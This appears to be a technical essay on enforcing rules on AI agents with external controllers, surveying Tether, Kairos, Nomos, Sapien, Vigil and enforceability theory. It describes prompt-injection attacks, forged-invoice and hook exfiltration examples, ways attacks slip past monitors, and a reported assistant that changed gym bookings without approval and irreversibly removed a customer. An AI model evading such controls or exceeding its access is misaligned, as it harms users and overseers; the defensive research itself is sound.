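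In another example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because the actions ran under a trusted identity. Security engineers call an agent misused this way a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A service that holds all the credentials could become one too, so it has to check who is making each request and what they are allowed to do.

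In a case from August, an AI assistant had more access than its task required. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report that the assistant had, without approval, changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. An account that could change only its owner's bookings would have prevented that removal, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

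Narrow access also limits the damage when the controller makes a mistake. If the bank itself rejects payments above $500 from the service's credential, a bug in the service cannot cause a $5,000 payment.

### What the controller can see

A controller may receive every request and still be unable to determine what a request will do. A transfer call includes its recipient and amount, but a shell command may only name a script to run. The same command could tidy a folder or upload the company's customer list, depending on the script's contents. Reading the script first helps only if its effects are predictable, and they often aren't when they depend on other files or a server's response.

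*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a controller that observes system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, so changes do not reach the real files. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, holds each outgoing request. Tether translates what it observes into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files; otherwise it discards them.

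The main example is a company inventory that an agent may read but must not send to an outside website. The agent first uploads a harmless status report, which is allowed. It then copies the inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Without a record of the copy, a controller can't allow the first upload and refuse the second.

Tether keeps a confidentiality label for every file, in the order Public, Internal, Sensitive, Secret. When a command copies file a to file b, the label of b changes:

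new label of b = label of a ⊔ label of b's folder

The symbol ⊔ means the stricter of the two labels. The inventory is Sensitive, so the report becomes Sensitive, and the policy allows uploads to outside sites only from Public files. The label would follow the data through any number of intermediate copies. The agent also has a label, which becomes stricter when it reads something sensitive and then passes to whatever it writes. Tether uses these labels to track where data came from, and it needs no information about why the agent wants to upload the file.

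System calls do not show exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second as possibly influenced by the first. This catches flows that Tether would otherwise miss, but it also blocks some harmless work. For instance, a search through every folder opens secret files, and Tether then restricts the agent as if the agent had read them.

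Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two collections of software tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. They compared Tether with two setups of Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second model reviews proposed commands. One used its default rules, and the other had Tether's policy added to its instructions.

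| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Neither version of Auto Mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts, as one would expect of a monitor that cannot see effects. But Auto Mode with the policy blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether. Sistla and colleagues defend many of Tether's 74 false blocks. In 50, the agent edited a protected file not mentioned in its task, and in seven it contacted an undeclared outside server. Some users would want a controller to stop those actions.

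The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs that used background processes or databases, which Tether can detect and block but cannot yet follow in detail. They also excluded runs in which the content itself was harmful, such as malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena would need a model to inspect the content. They refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the score is probably higher than it would be on new tasks.

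Tether goes further than most controllers on Anderson's third question. Its policies are written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never reaches an agent that starts without any. The proofs cover abstract actions, but not the software that translates system calls into those actions. An AI agent that tried to defeat early versions of Tether succeeded in up to 40% of attempts. After two rounds of repairs it no longer succeeded, but this result covers only one attacker and ten tasks.

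Observing effects also has limits. Tether can discard a change to a file, but it cannot recall a network request that it has already forwarded, even if the same command later does something forbidden. Most web traffic is also encrypted, and the prototype decrypts it only for the imitation websites in the tests. At the level of system calls, the plumber's $250 is therefore an unreadable message to the bank's server. The amount is readable in the tool call, so an agent that both moves money and runs scripts needs controls at both levels.

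### Separate but not independent

Running the controller on another machine, with its own credentials, stops the agent from altering it but does not stop the two from failing together. Suppose a thief has changed the plumber's account number in the user's address book. The assistant reads the number and proposes a payment to the thief. The controller looks up the recipient in the same address book, finds a match and permits a payment it was meant to stop, even though nobody has bypassed or altered the controller.

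Software engineers once hoped to avoid such failures by having different people write the same program. Several versions would run side by side, and the system would use the majority's answer. The predicted gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. All the students worked from the same specification, for a system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

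They then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made similar mistakes. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson traced about half the faults to mistakes that two or more programs shared, and in their preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities.

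Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. The tenfold excess certainly can't be applied to agents, since an agent and its controller do different jobs. But the experiment shows that keeping developers apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently.

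The effect on a controller can be large. Take an invented agent that proposes a harmful action 1 time in 1,000, and a controller that misses 1 harmful action in 100. If the failures are independent, harm gets through once in 100,000 actions. Now suppose that a tenth of the harmful proposals have a cause that also defeats the controller, such as the altered address book, and that the controller still misses 1 in 100 of the rest:

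1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200

Harm is now nearly 11 times as frequent, and the shared cause accounts for about 92% of it. Improving the controller's ordinary checks would therefore barely help. Even if the controller missed only 1 in 1,000 of the other harmful proposals, the overall rate of harm would still be about 1 in 9,900. Halving the share of proposals with a shared cause would lower the rate to about 1 in 16,800.

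In the address-book case, the controller needs its own source for the account number, such as a list that only the user can change. A fixed rule that never reads the invoice also removes one shared cause of error, because a malicious invoice that misleads the agent cannot affect the rule. A second model that reads the same text can still be misled. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having a secondary agent check new tasks against policy and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. But two copies of one model that read the same email probably have more in common than the students at two universities did, so their agreement may be weak evidence that an action is safe.

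Testing can reveal a large overlap, provided the tests use the agent's own harmful proposals rather than a separate set of examples. In 100,000 actions, the invented agent would make about 100 harmful proposals. The controller would miss about one of them if failures were independent, and about 11 with the shared cause. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail. Even to support a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 actions with no harmful ones getting through.

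## Which rules can it enforce in principle?

No controller can enforce certain rules, however well engineers protect it, because it must decide on each action without information about what the agent will do later. It has only the trace, which is the sequence of actions that have taken effect so far, and the action the agent now proposes.

The $500 daily cap on transfers to one recipient needs nothing more than this. Suppose the assistant proposes three transfers to the plumber in one day:

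| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if it runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | Permit |
| $250 | $200 | $450 | Permit |
| $100 | $450 | $550 | Refuse |

The refused transfer does not count towards the total, so a later transfer of $50 would still pass. If the $100 transfer had run, no later action could have undone the violation, because the day's total never goes down. Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property, which means that every violation happens at some finite point in the trace and nothing that follows can undo it.

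By contrast, no finite trace can prove a violation of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An assistant that has paid the plumber but not yet confirmed the payment has not broken the rule, because the confirmation may still come.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and his reasoning has three steps:

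1. The monitor sees a single run of the program. The rule must therefore judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. If the trace already breaks the rule, the program might end there, so the monitor cannot let it pass in the hope that later steps will put things right. A trace that breaks the rule must therefore count as a violation however it continues.
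3. The monitor has to act after a finite number of steps, so every run that breaks the rule must break it at some finite point.

A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property. Schneider also introduced a way of writing such rules, the security automaton, which consists of a set of states and the steps that the program may take from each. His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file:

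```
                      FileRead
start --> [no file read] ------> [file read]
            |      ^               |     ^
            +------+               +-----+
         any step except        any step except
            FileRead                 Send
```

In the first state, the program may do anything, including send. Reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, which has no arrow for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send. No arrow leads back to the first state, so the ban is permanent. The rule that the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access works the same way, with the revocation in place of the file read. The transfer cap needs a separate state for every possible total, so it is easier to store the running total, spent, and test whether spent + v ≤ 500, where v is the new amount.

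The labels on the arrows must be defined as carefully as the arrows. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule works only if "Send" covers them all. For example, an agent can send data by opening a web address that contains it.

Agent controllers usually refuse one action and let the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors halt the whole program. He also considered monitors that could do either, and found that they can't enforce any more rules than monitors that only halt. He found that monitors are simple to combine, too. If one enforces the cap and another enforces the revocation rule, every action that passes both monitors complies with both rules.

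A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any looser one, and a monitor that refuses everything never breaks a safety property. Later work therefore requires a controller to be both sound, meaning that nothing that takes effect breaks the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant behaviour alone. A monitor that refuses everything is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks compliant behaviour.

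### Waiting times and secrets

One common security rule is that nobody should wait forever for a shared resource, such as a printer. Schneider points out that this is not a safety property, because the wait might end at the next step, no matter how long it has lasted.

Setting a maximum wait turns the rule into a safety property, since a violation now happens when the limit passes. Whether a monitor can enforce it depends on how the rule measures the wait. If the limit is 1,000 steps of the program, the monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. If the limit is 60 seconds, the monitor cannot prevent a violation, because time keeps passing after the program halts. Some safety properties are therefore unenforceable. Even the limit on steps does not guarantee that anybody gets the printer, because the monitor can keep to the limit by halting the program.

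Secrecy is unenforceable for another reason, which is that whether a run leaks a secret depends on what other runs are possible. Suppose an assistant knows a secret, either 0 or 1, and sends a reply, also 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, the recipient learns nothing about the secret from the reply. If the reply always equals the secret, the recipient learns the secret, but both of the runs that can now occur could also occur in the harmless case. A test that looks at one run at a time therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Similarly, if an assistant reads a medical letter and then declines a meeting, its trace does not show whether the refusal discloses anything, because that depends on whether the assistant would have declined without the letter.

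Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule in place of secrecy. The ban on sending after reading a file is one substitute, and it blocks many harmless messages. Tether's sensitivity labels are a milder substitute, but they also block some harmless work.

### What a controller can see but not prevent

Schneider's remark about the clock applies to much more than clocks. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), divided actions into those that a monitor can prevent, which they call controllable, and those that it can only observe. They compared two rules:

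- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

Both rules are safety properties, but only the first is enforceable. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed. Under the second rule, suppose a request arrives and three time units pass with no delivery. The system has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The next clock tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

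A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent, and a program can check each step in finite time. Basin and colleagues showed that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider had shown only which rules cannot be enforced.

An agent's controller can observe but not prevent the user's revocation, an incoming email or the arrival of midnight. It can still enforce a rule against sending anything after the user revokes permission, because the assistant can break that rule only by sending something. It can't enforce "Answer every complaint within 24 hours", because the violation happens when the time runs out. The controller could raise an alarm, but something else would have to write the answer.

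A small change in wording can sometimes make a rule enforceable. A controller cannot guarantee that an account's balance never falls below $1,000 if the bank may deduct a fee. But if it has the current balance, it can prevent the assistant from making any transfer that would take the balance below that amount.

Basin and colleagues also asked whether software could check that a rule is enforceable before anyone deploys it. Software can do this for rules that a fixed, finite set of states can express, such as the ban on sending after reading, although the check may take very long in the worst case. They proved that no general procedure exists for rules written as context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

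### Monitors that can hold an action back

A monitor that can do more than stop a program can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule about payments and confirmations. When the program tries to make a payment, the monitor holds it back but lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through. If the program later issues the confirmation, the monitor releases both. Otherwise the monitor never releases the payment, so no payment goes out without its confirmation. Databases use a similar method when they collect the changes in a transaction and apply them only once the transaction is complete.

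Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for a large class of rules, which they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless run complies exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far complies. The monitor can release the actions it is holding at each of those points. The class includes every safety property and some other rules, such as "a program that does anything must eventually run an audit". The proof assumes that doing nothing complies with the rule and that a program can decide whether a given finite run complies.

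A small change to a rule can take it out of this class. If one confirmation covers all earlier payments, the trace so far complies each time a confirmation arrives. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the assistant might always start a new payment before it confirms the last one. At least one payment is then always outstanding, so the trace so far never complies, even though the assistant eventually confirms every payment. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with resources that a program opens and closes. A monitor that may reorder actions could still enforce the rule by releasing each payment together with its own confirmation, provided the new order is acceptable.

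The method also depends on pretending that an action has happened, and Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes impossible. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because no reply will come. Some actions have different effects if they run later, and a monitor may lack a secret key that it needs to carry out an action for the program. Agents often depend on the results of their actions, so these exceptions cover much of what they do.

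### Controllers that must decide at once

Ray applies this theory to controllers that decide on each tool call before it runs, when the effect is irreversible. The controller sees the actions that have taken effect and the new proposal. It can allow the proposal, block it or substitute another action. Ray's main theorem states that such a controller can enforce a rule, soundly and transparently, if and only if two conditions hold:

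- The rule is a safety property.
- The controller's memory is sufficient to recognise every trace that does not yet break the rule.

In Ray's model, the memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values (such as the logged-in user's name), and counters, possibly one for each recipient. When a rule depends on meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data, the theorem assumes that this is judged correctly. Ray separately analyses judges that make mistakes.

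One direction of the proof is a construction. If both conditions hold, the controller tracks the trace and blocks exactly the actions that would break the rule, so it prevents every violation and never refuses a compliant agent's actions.

The other direction shows that no controller can do better. Under the payment rule, suppose the assistant pays the plumber and then reads emails forever without confirming. At every moment, the trace so far could still be the start of a compliant run, because the next action might be the confirmation. A transparent controller must not interfere with compliant runs, and it cannot distinguish this run from one of them, so it allows each action and the complete run breaks the rule. Ray's proof applies the same reasoning to any rule that is not a safety property, because such a rule always has some run that violates it even though every finite beginning of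 that run could still lead to a compliant one.

Neither deciding at random nor substituting another action helps. Asking a person helps only with individual cases, and Ray's result covers only a person who always returns a safe action.

Irreversibility only partly explains the gap between these controllers and edit automata, though Ray attributes the gap to it. A controller could still hold an irreversible payment before it runs. Ray's definition of transparency rules out this delay by requiring the actions that take effect to match the agent's compliant proposals at every step. The theorem therefore applies to controllers that must answer immediately. A decision such as Faramesh's DEFER, which suspends an action, falls outside the model. Suspension alone would not enforce the payment rule, however, because an assistant waiting for the bank's answer may never reach the confirmation. The controller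 would also have to give the assistant a stand-in answer.

Designers who want immediate decisions can often find a safety property close to the rule they had in mind. For example, the controller could refuse any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, so the assistant could leave at most one payment unconfirmed. It could instead require a message to the plumber before the payment, which prevents unannounced payments but allows announcements of payments that never arrive.

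### Will the rule ever refuse anything?

A controller can enforce a rule that nobody can fully analyse. Ray considers a basic check that a company might want to run on its rules before using them, which is whether a rule can ever refuse anything. One that can't may contain a mistake, such as a cap that applies only to transfers both above $500 and below $50.

If the rules are expressive enough, no program can perform this check in every case. Ray proves this for rules that use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, which are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray shows how to turn a program into a rule that refuses something exactly when the program finishes, and no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. Such a rule is still easy to enforce, because the controller only has to follow it one step at a time.

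Caps and revocations avoid the problem because they need only a restricted class of rules, which Ray defines. In this class, counters never go down, every test compares a single counter (with or without the new amount) with a fixed number, and what happens to one recipient cannot affect the test for another. A program can always determine whether a rule in this class can refuse anything. The memory it needs grows moderately with the length of the rules, though the time may grow much faster. Two simplifications make the analysis possible.

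The first is that large totals are interchangeable. Once the plumber's total is above $500, the cap refuses every further transfer to her, whether the total is $501 or $5 million. The analysis can therefore replace the total n with

min(n, 501)

and, for whole dollars, consider only the 502 values from 0 to 501.

The second is that the analysis only has to consider one recipient. If a sequence of transfers to a thousand people breaks the cap, the transfers to one of those people break it on their own, so the analysis can ignore the other 999. Days work the same way. The controller keeps a separate counter for each combination of recipient and date, so a new day starts with a new counter at zero and no counter ever has to go down. The revocation rule is simpler because it needs no counter.

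A small change to a cap can take it out of this class. Suppose the company wants to limit net transfers, so that a $100 refund from the plumber makes room for another $100 payment. The total must now go down as well as up, which the class forbids. The company could keep separate counters for payments and refunds, but the rule would then have to compare them, which the class also forbids. Ray's guarantee therefore no longer applies, although the net cap is as easy to enforce as the original and a different method might still be able to analyse it.

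These results come from proofs, not trials with agents. Ray also ran a program that compared the simplified analysis with the full rules for caps of up to three and traces of up to five actions, but this only checks for mistakes in the reasoning.

### Kairos and held effects

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of holding back actions to AI agents. It argues that the first step of an attack often looks like ordinary work, so a controller that must decide immediately will either block useful actions or let attacks begin.

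In one example, an agent sets up a software project by following a guide from the internet. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever somebody saves a new version of the project. Many legitimate projects use hooks. Kairos writes the hook to a copy of the files that only the agent sees, rather than blocking it or installing it in the real project. When the agent saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. Kairos blocks that request and, given this evidence, discards the hook.

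The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and Kairos checks everything that passes between the machine and the project files or the network. It refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as its destination, come from sources the operator trusts, and if its data is allowed to go there. Kairos holds everything else, and the agent continues on the assumption that the held effects will go ahead. A judge releases or refuses them before they become irreversible. The judge is a separate language model by default, and it is given the user's task and what the agent has done since. Kairos can hold an effect without information about the agent's goal, but in this design the decision to release or refuse it depends on the user's purpose.

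Not every effect can wait:

| Kind of effect | Example | How Kairos handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Stageable | Writing a file | Applies the change to a copy, then commits or discards it |
| Stallable | A request whose reply only reports success | Delays the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Blocking | Fetching a web page that the agent needs to read | Decides before sending the request |

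For blocking effects, Kairos has to decide without seeing what follows, as Ray's controllers do. These effects can do harm, since a request for a page can carry stolen data in its address. A payment may or may not be blocking. Kairos can delay it if the assistant needs only to know that the payment succeeded, but not if the assistant needs the bank's reference number for its message to the plumber, because a stand-in reply can't supply that number.

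Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Test | Attacks that succeed, without and with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
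|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% and 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% and 8.8% | 66.7% and 65.3% |

Successful attacks fell substantially in all three. The small differences in completed tasks mean little, because Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once and took the AgentDyn and AutoDojo figures for agents without Kairos from earlier publications. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document. The judge treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own.

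On AgentDojo, a strict version of Kairos that refused everything it would otherwise have held stopped about as many attacks as the full version but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Hempel and colleagues credit holding and the judge together with restoring the rest. But the strict version lacks both, and they report no version in which the judge decides immediately, so the judge alone might account for most of the improvement. They also acknowledge that no existing test includes an attack made up of individually legitimate steps, which is where holding should help most.

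The tests did not use the virtual machine either. The tools in all three collections are simulated, so an adapter passed the name and arguments of each tool call to Kairos as an event, whereas the deployed system receives only file operations and network requests. In separate measurements, the real mechanism added about 1.9 ms to each file operation and 1.2 ms to each request.

Holding an effect also causes problems when later steps depend on it. On AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 55.5% of their tasks without Kairos and 37.1% with it. Tasks kept 90% of their success rate when they continued past one held effect, but only 62% when they continued past two or more. The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time, so it must decide on that group when another effect needs holding. Kairos can discard a file or a request, but it cannot remove the stand-in reply from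 the agent's memory. It has to tell the agent that the action never happened, and the agent may already have planned several steps around the action.

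## Where do the rules come from, and who checks them?

When writing the policy, the person who chose the $500 cap had to consider which bills the assistant would pay, what those bills usually cost and how much they could afford to lose. The controller can then apply the cap without information about what the transfers are for, because it only adds up the amounts and compares the total with $500.

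This division keeps the agent's arguments out of each decision, but the controller then depends on how well the rule's writer anticipated the situation. The cap would block a $3,000 payment to the plumber for a new boiler, even if the user wants it, but allow a $400 payment to a thief. A writer who knows more about the task can write a tighter rule, so it matters whether somebody writes one set of rules for all tasks or a program generates new rules for each request.

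### Rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing rules by hand. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also have a colleague called Bob, so the rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
  !is_to_family_member
enforce
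  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the exclamation mark means "not", and the last part sets the response. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have a language model re-examine the situation, though re-examination returns the decision to a model.

The rule does not define who counts as family, so somebody has to write `is_to_family_member` as ordinary code and give it a list of relatives. If that code only compares first names, it will allow the payment to the colleague.

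Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec with agents that run code, control robots or drive vehicles. It prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous robot action, and the vehicles obeyed the law in every scenario. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. For the robots, 95.56% of what these rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. In driving, the o1-written rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios.

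Other policy languages divide the work in similar ways. Rules written in Cedar, a general language for access control, determine whether a user or program may perform an action on a resource. For example, a rule could allow transfers only to recipients listed as family. Cedar's analyser finds rules that conflict or have no effect. Progent's rules allow or deny a tool call based on the tool's name and arguments. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites Progent's published results, in which hand-written policies reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to zero.

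### Rules compiled from a written policy

Many companies already have their rules in prose. Nomos, which Yu and colleagues developed at the company Corners, translates such a document into rules before any agent uses them. One airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Software first splits the document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the rule should govern. It does this five times, because its choices vary, and Nomos keeps only the rules that a majority of the runs produce. Ordinary software checks the candidates and stores each surviving rule with its source. In simplified form, the result is:

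```
forbid:  update_reservation_flights
while:   cabin_is_basic_economy
source:  "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

No language model takes part in enforcement. People still have to write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates them.

Nomos evaluates conditions using only structured tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. Each confirmation covers one attempt. In one test, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and Nomos blocked the agent's silent retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation.

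Whether a missing fact blocks an action depends on how the rule is written. The rule "No booking until the customer confirms" blocks the booking if Nomos has no record of a confirmation. The rule "No changes while the ticket is basic economy" allows the change if Nomos has no record of the ticket type. The compiler therefore prefers the "until" form, which fails closed, for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

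The checks matter because many of the model's rules would not have worked. A retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. Nomos removed those two tools from the rule, using a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition. Other candidate rules depended on details that the tool's request does not contain. Structural defects affected 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail candidates. After repairs, merging and voting, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

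A working rule can still misstate the policy. The basic-economy rule passed every check, yet it stops customers from upgrading their cabin while keeping the same flights, which the airline's policy allows. To find such mistakes, Yu and colleagues replay the rules on recorded conversations in which an agent without a controller completed its task. One telecoms policy says to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbids requesting payment when a bill is overdue. In the replay, this rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests, and Nomos flagged it because the refusal rate exceeded 90%. The replay did not flag the basic-economy rule, and it would not flag a rule that is too lenient, since such a rule refuses little.

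Yu and colleagues tested Nomos on τ²-bench, which simulates conversations between customers and a service agent. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with the open-weight model gemma-4-26B as the agent. They used a separate set of hand-written rules to determine which database changes were violations.

| Measure | Airline, without and with Nomos | Retail, without and with Nomos |
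|---|---|---|
| Requests to change data that reached the tools | 353 and 116 | 611 and 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% and 2.6% | 30.8% and 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% and 47.6% | 52.4% and 50.2% |

The counts with Nomos leave out the requests it refused, 226 in the airline tasks and 208 in retail. Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, though the airline gain becomes significant when a task must succeed in two, three or four trials. The size of the drop in violations depends partly on how one reads the policies. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without Nomos are 36.8% and 13.6%.

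AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of policy for each of its four sets of tasks. In banking, successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the set based on Slack, a messaging service, successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules allow messages and links only to targets that the user has named, but ordinary work in Slack often involves targets that the agent finds by reading.

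### Rules generated for one task

A fixed policy applies the same rules to every request, but sending money is appropriate when the user asks for a refund and theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, therefore have a language model write a new policy for each request. The model writes it before the agent starts, using only the request and the tools' documentation.

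For "Pay the plumber's invoice from this morning and let her know", a policy in Sapien's notation might be:

```
read_inbox@mail
  . transfer(to=PREDICATE(is_her_account),
             amount=PREDICATE(is_invoice_total))
  . send_email(to=PREDICATE(is_her_address))
```

Each dot means "then", so the agent cannot pay before it has read the inbox. The label `@mail` saves what the agent read. Each predicate is a short Python function, also written by the model, that checks one value. If the invoice in `mail` is for $250, `is_invoice_total` rejects $2,500. The policy allows only one transfer, so a second would fail too. But if `is_her_account` accepts any account number in an email with the plumber's name in it, a forged invoice will pass.

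Sapien turns this text into an automaton like Schneider's, but with stored values. When a task has parts that can overlap, such as forwarding an invoice and replying to Bob, a search of the inbox could belong to either part. Sapien tracks both possibilities until a later action rules one out.

Some requests do not contain enough information for a complete policy. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, the first policy allows the agent only to fetch that page and has a placeholder for the remaining rules. Once the agent has fetched the page, the model writes rules for the tasks on it, and Sapien inserts them. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to delegate to the page, and the alternative would be to allow any action after the fetch.

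Other conditions depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A predicate can call a language model with only that question and the two texts. If malicious text in the document makes the model wrongly answer yes, the agent can send a bad summary, but still only to the recipient that the policy names.

Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent and checking whether the policy allows any sequence of actions that achieves the attacker's goal. They also assumed that models answer every question the way the attacker wants. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools generated for each task, using AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a collection of 108 longer tasks with over 600 tools.

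| Test | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon separates the two methods more clearly because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs. In each test, over 80% of the attacks that Sapien allowed depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On Toolathlon, the success rate stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy, but the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

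Rules based on a user's request are weak where the request is vague. Yu and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the version that generates a policy for each task, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks occurred on two requests to pay a bill, one of which was "pay the bill, like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so the generated policy could not restrict who was paid. Nomos blocked the attackers' payments because its standing rule allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. In the other bill-paying task, it also blocked the legitimate payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

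### Rules that come with a skill

Agents increasingly use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools written by third parties. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as a requirement to validate a file before using it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes a controller that enforces these rules. The controller converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events, and a language model translates the documentation into statements about those events. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then checks the statements against the list.

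In one example, an agent processes video from a moving car to find pedestrians and other vehicles. It estimates the camera's motion, saves the estimate as M and uses M to compare frames. The rule is, in simplified form:

precedence(use x, validate x)

This means the agent may use a result x only after it has validated that same x. The agent validated the final output but not M. The output passed its format check, so a controller that looked at each call alone would find nothing wrong, but Vigil flags the step that uses M.

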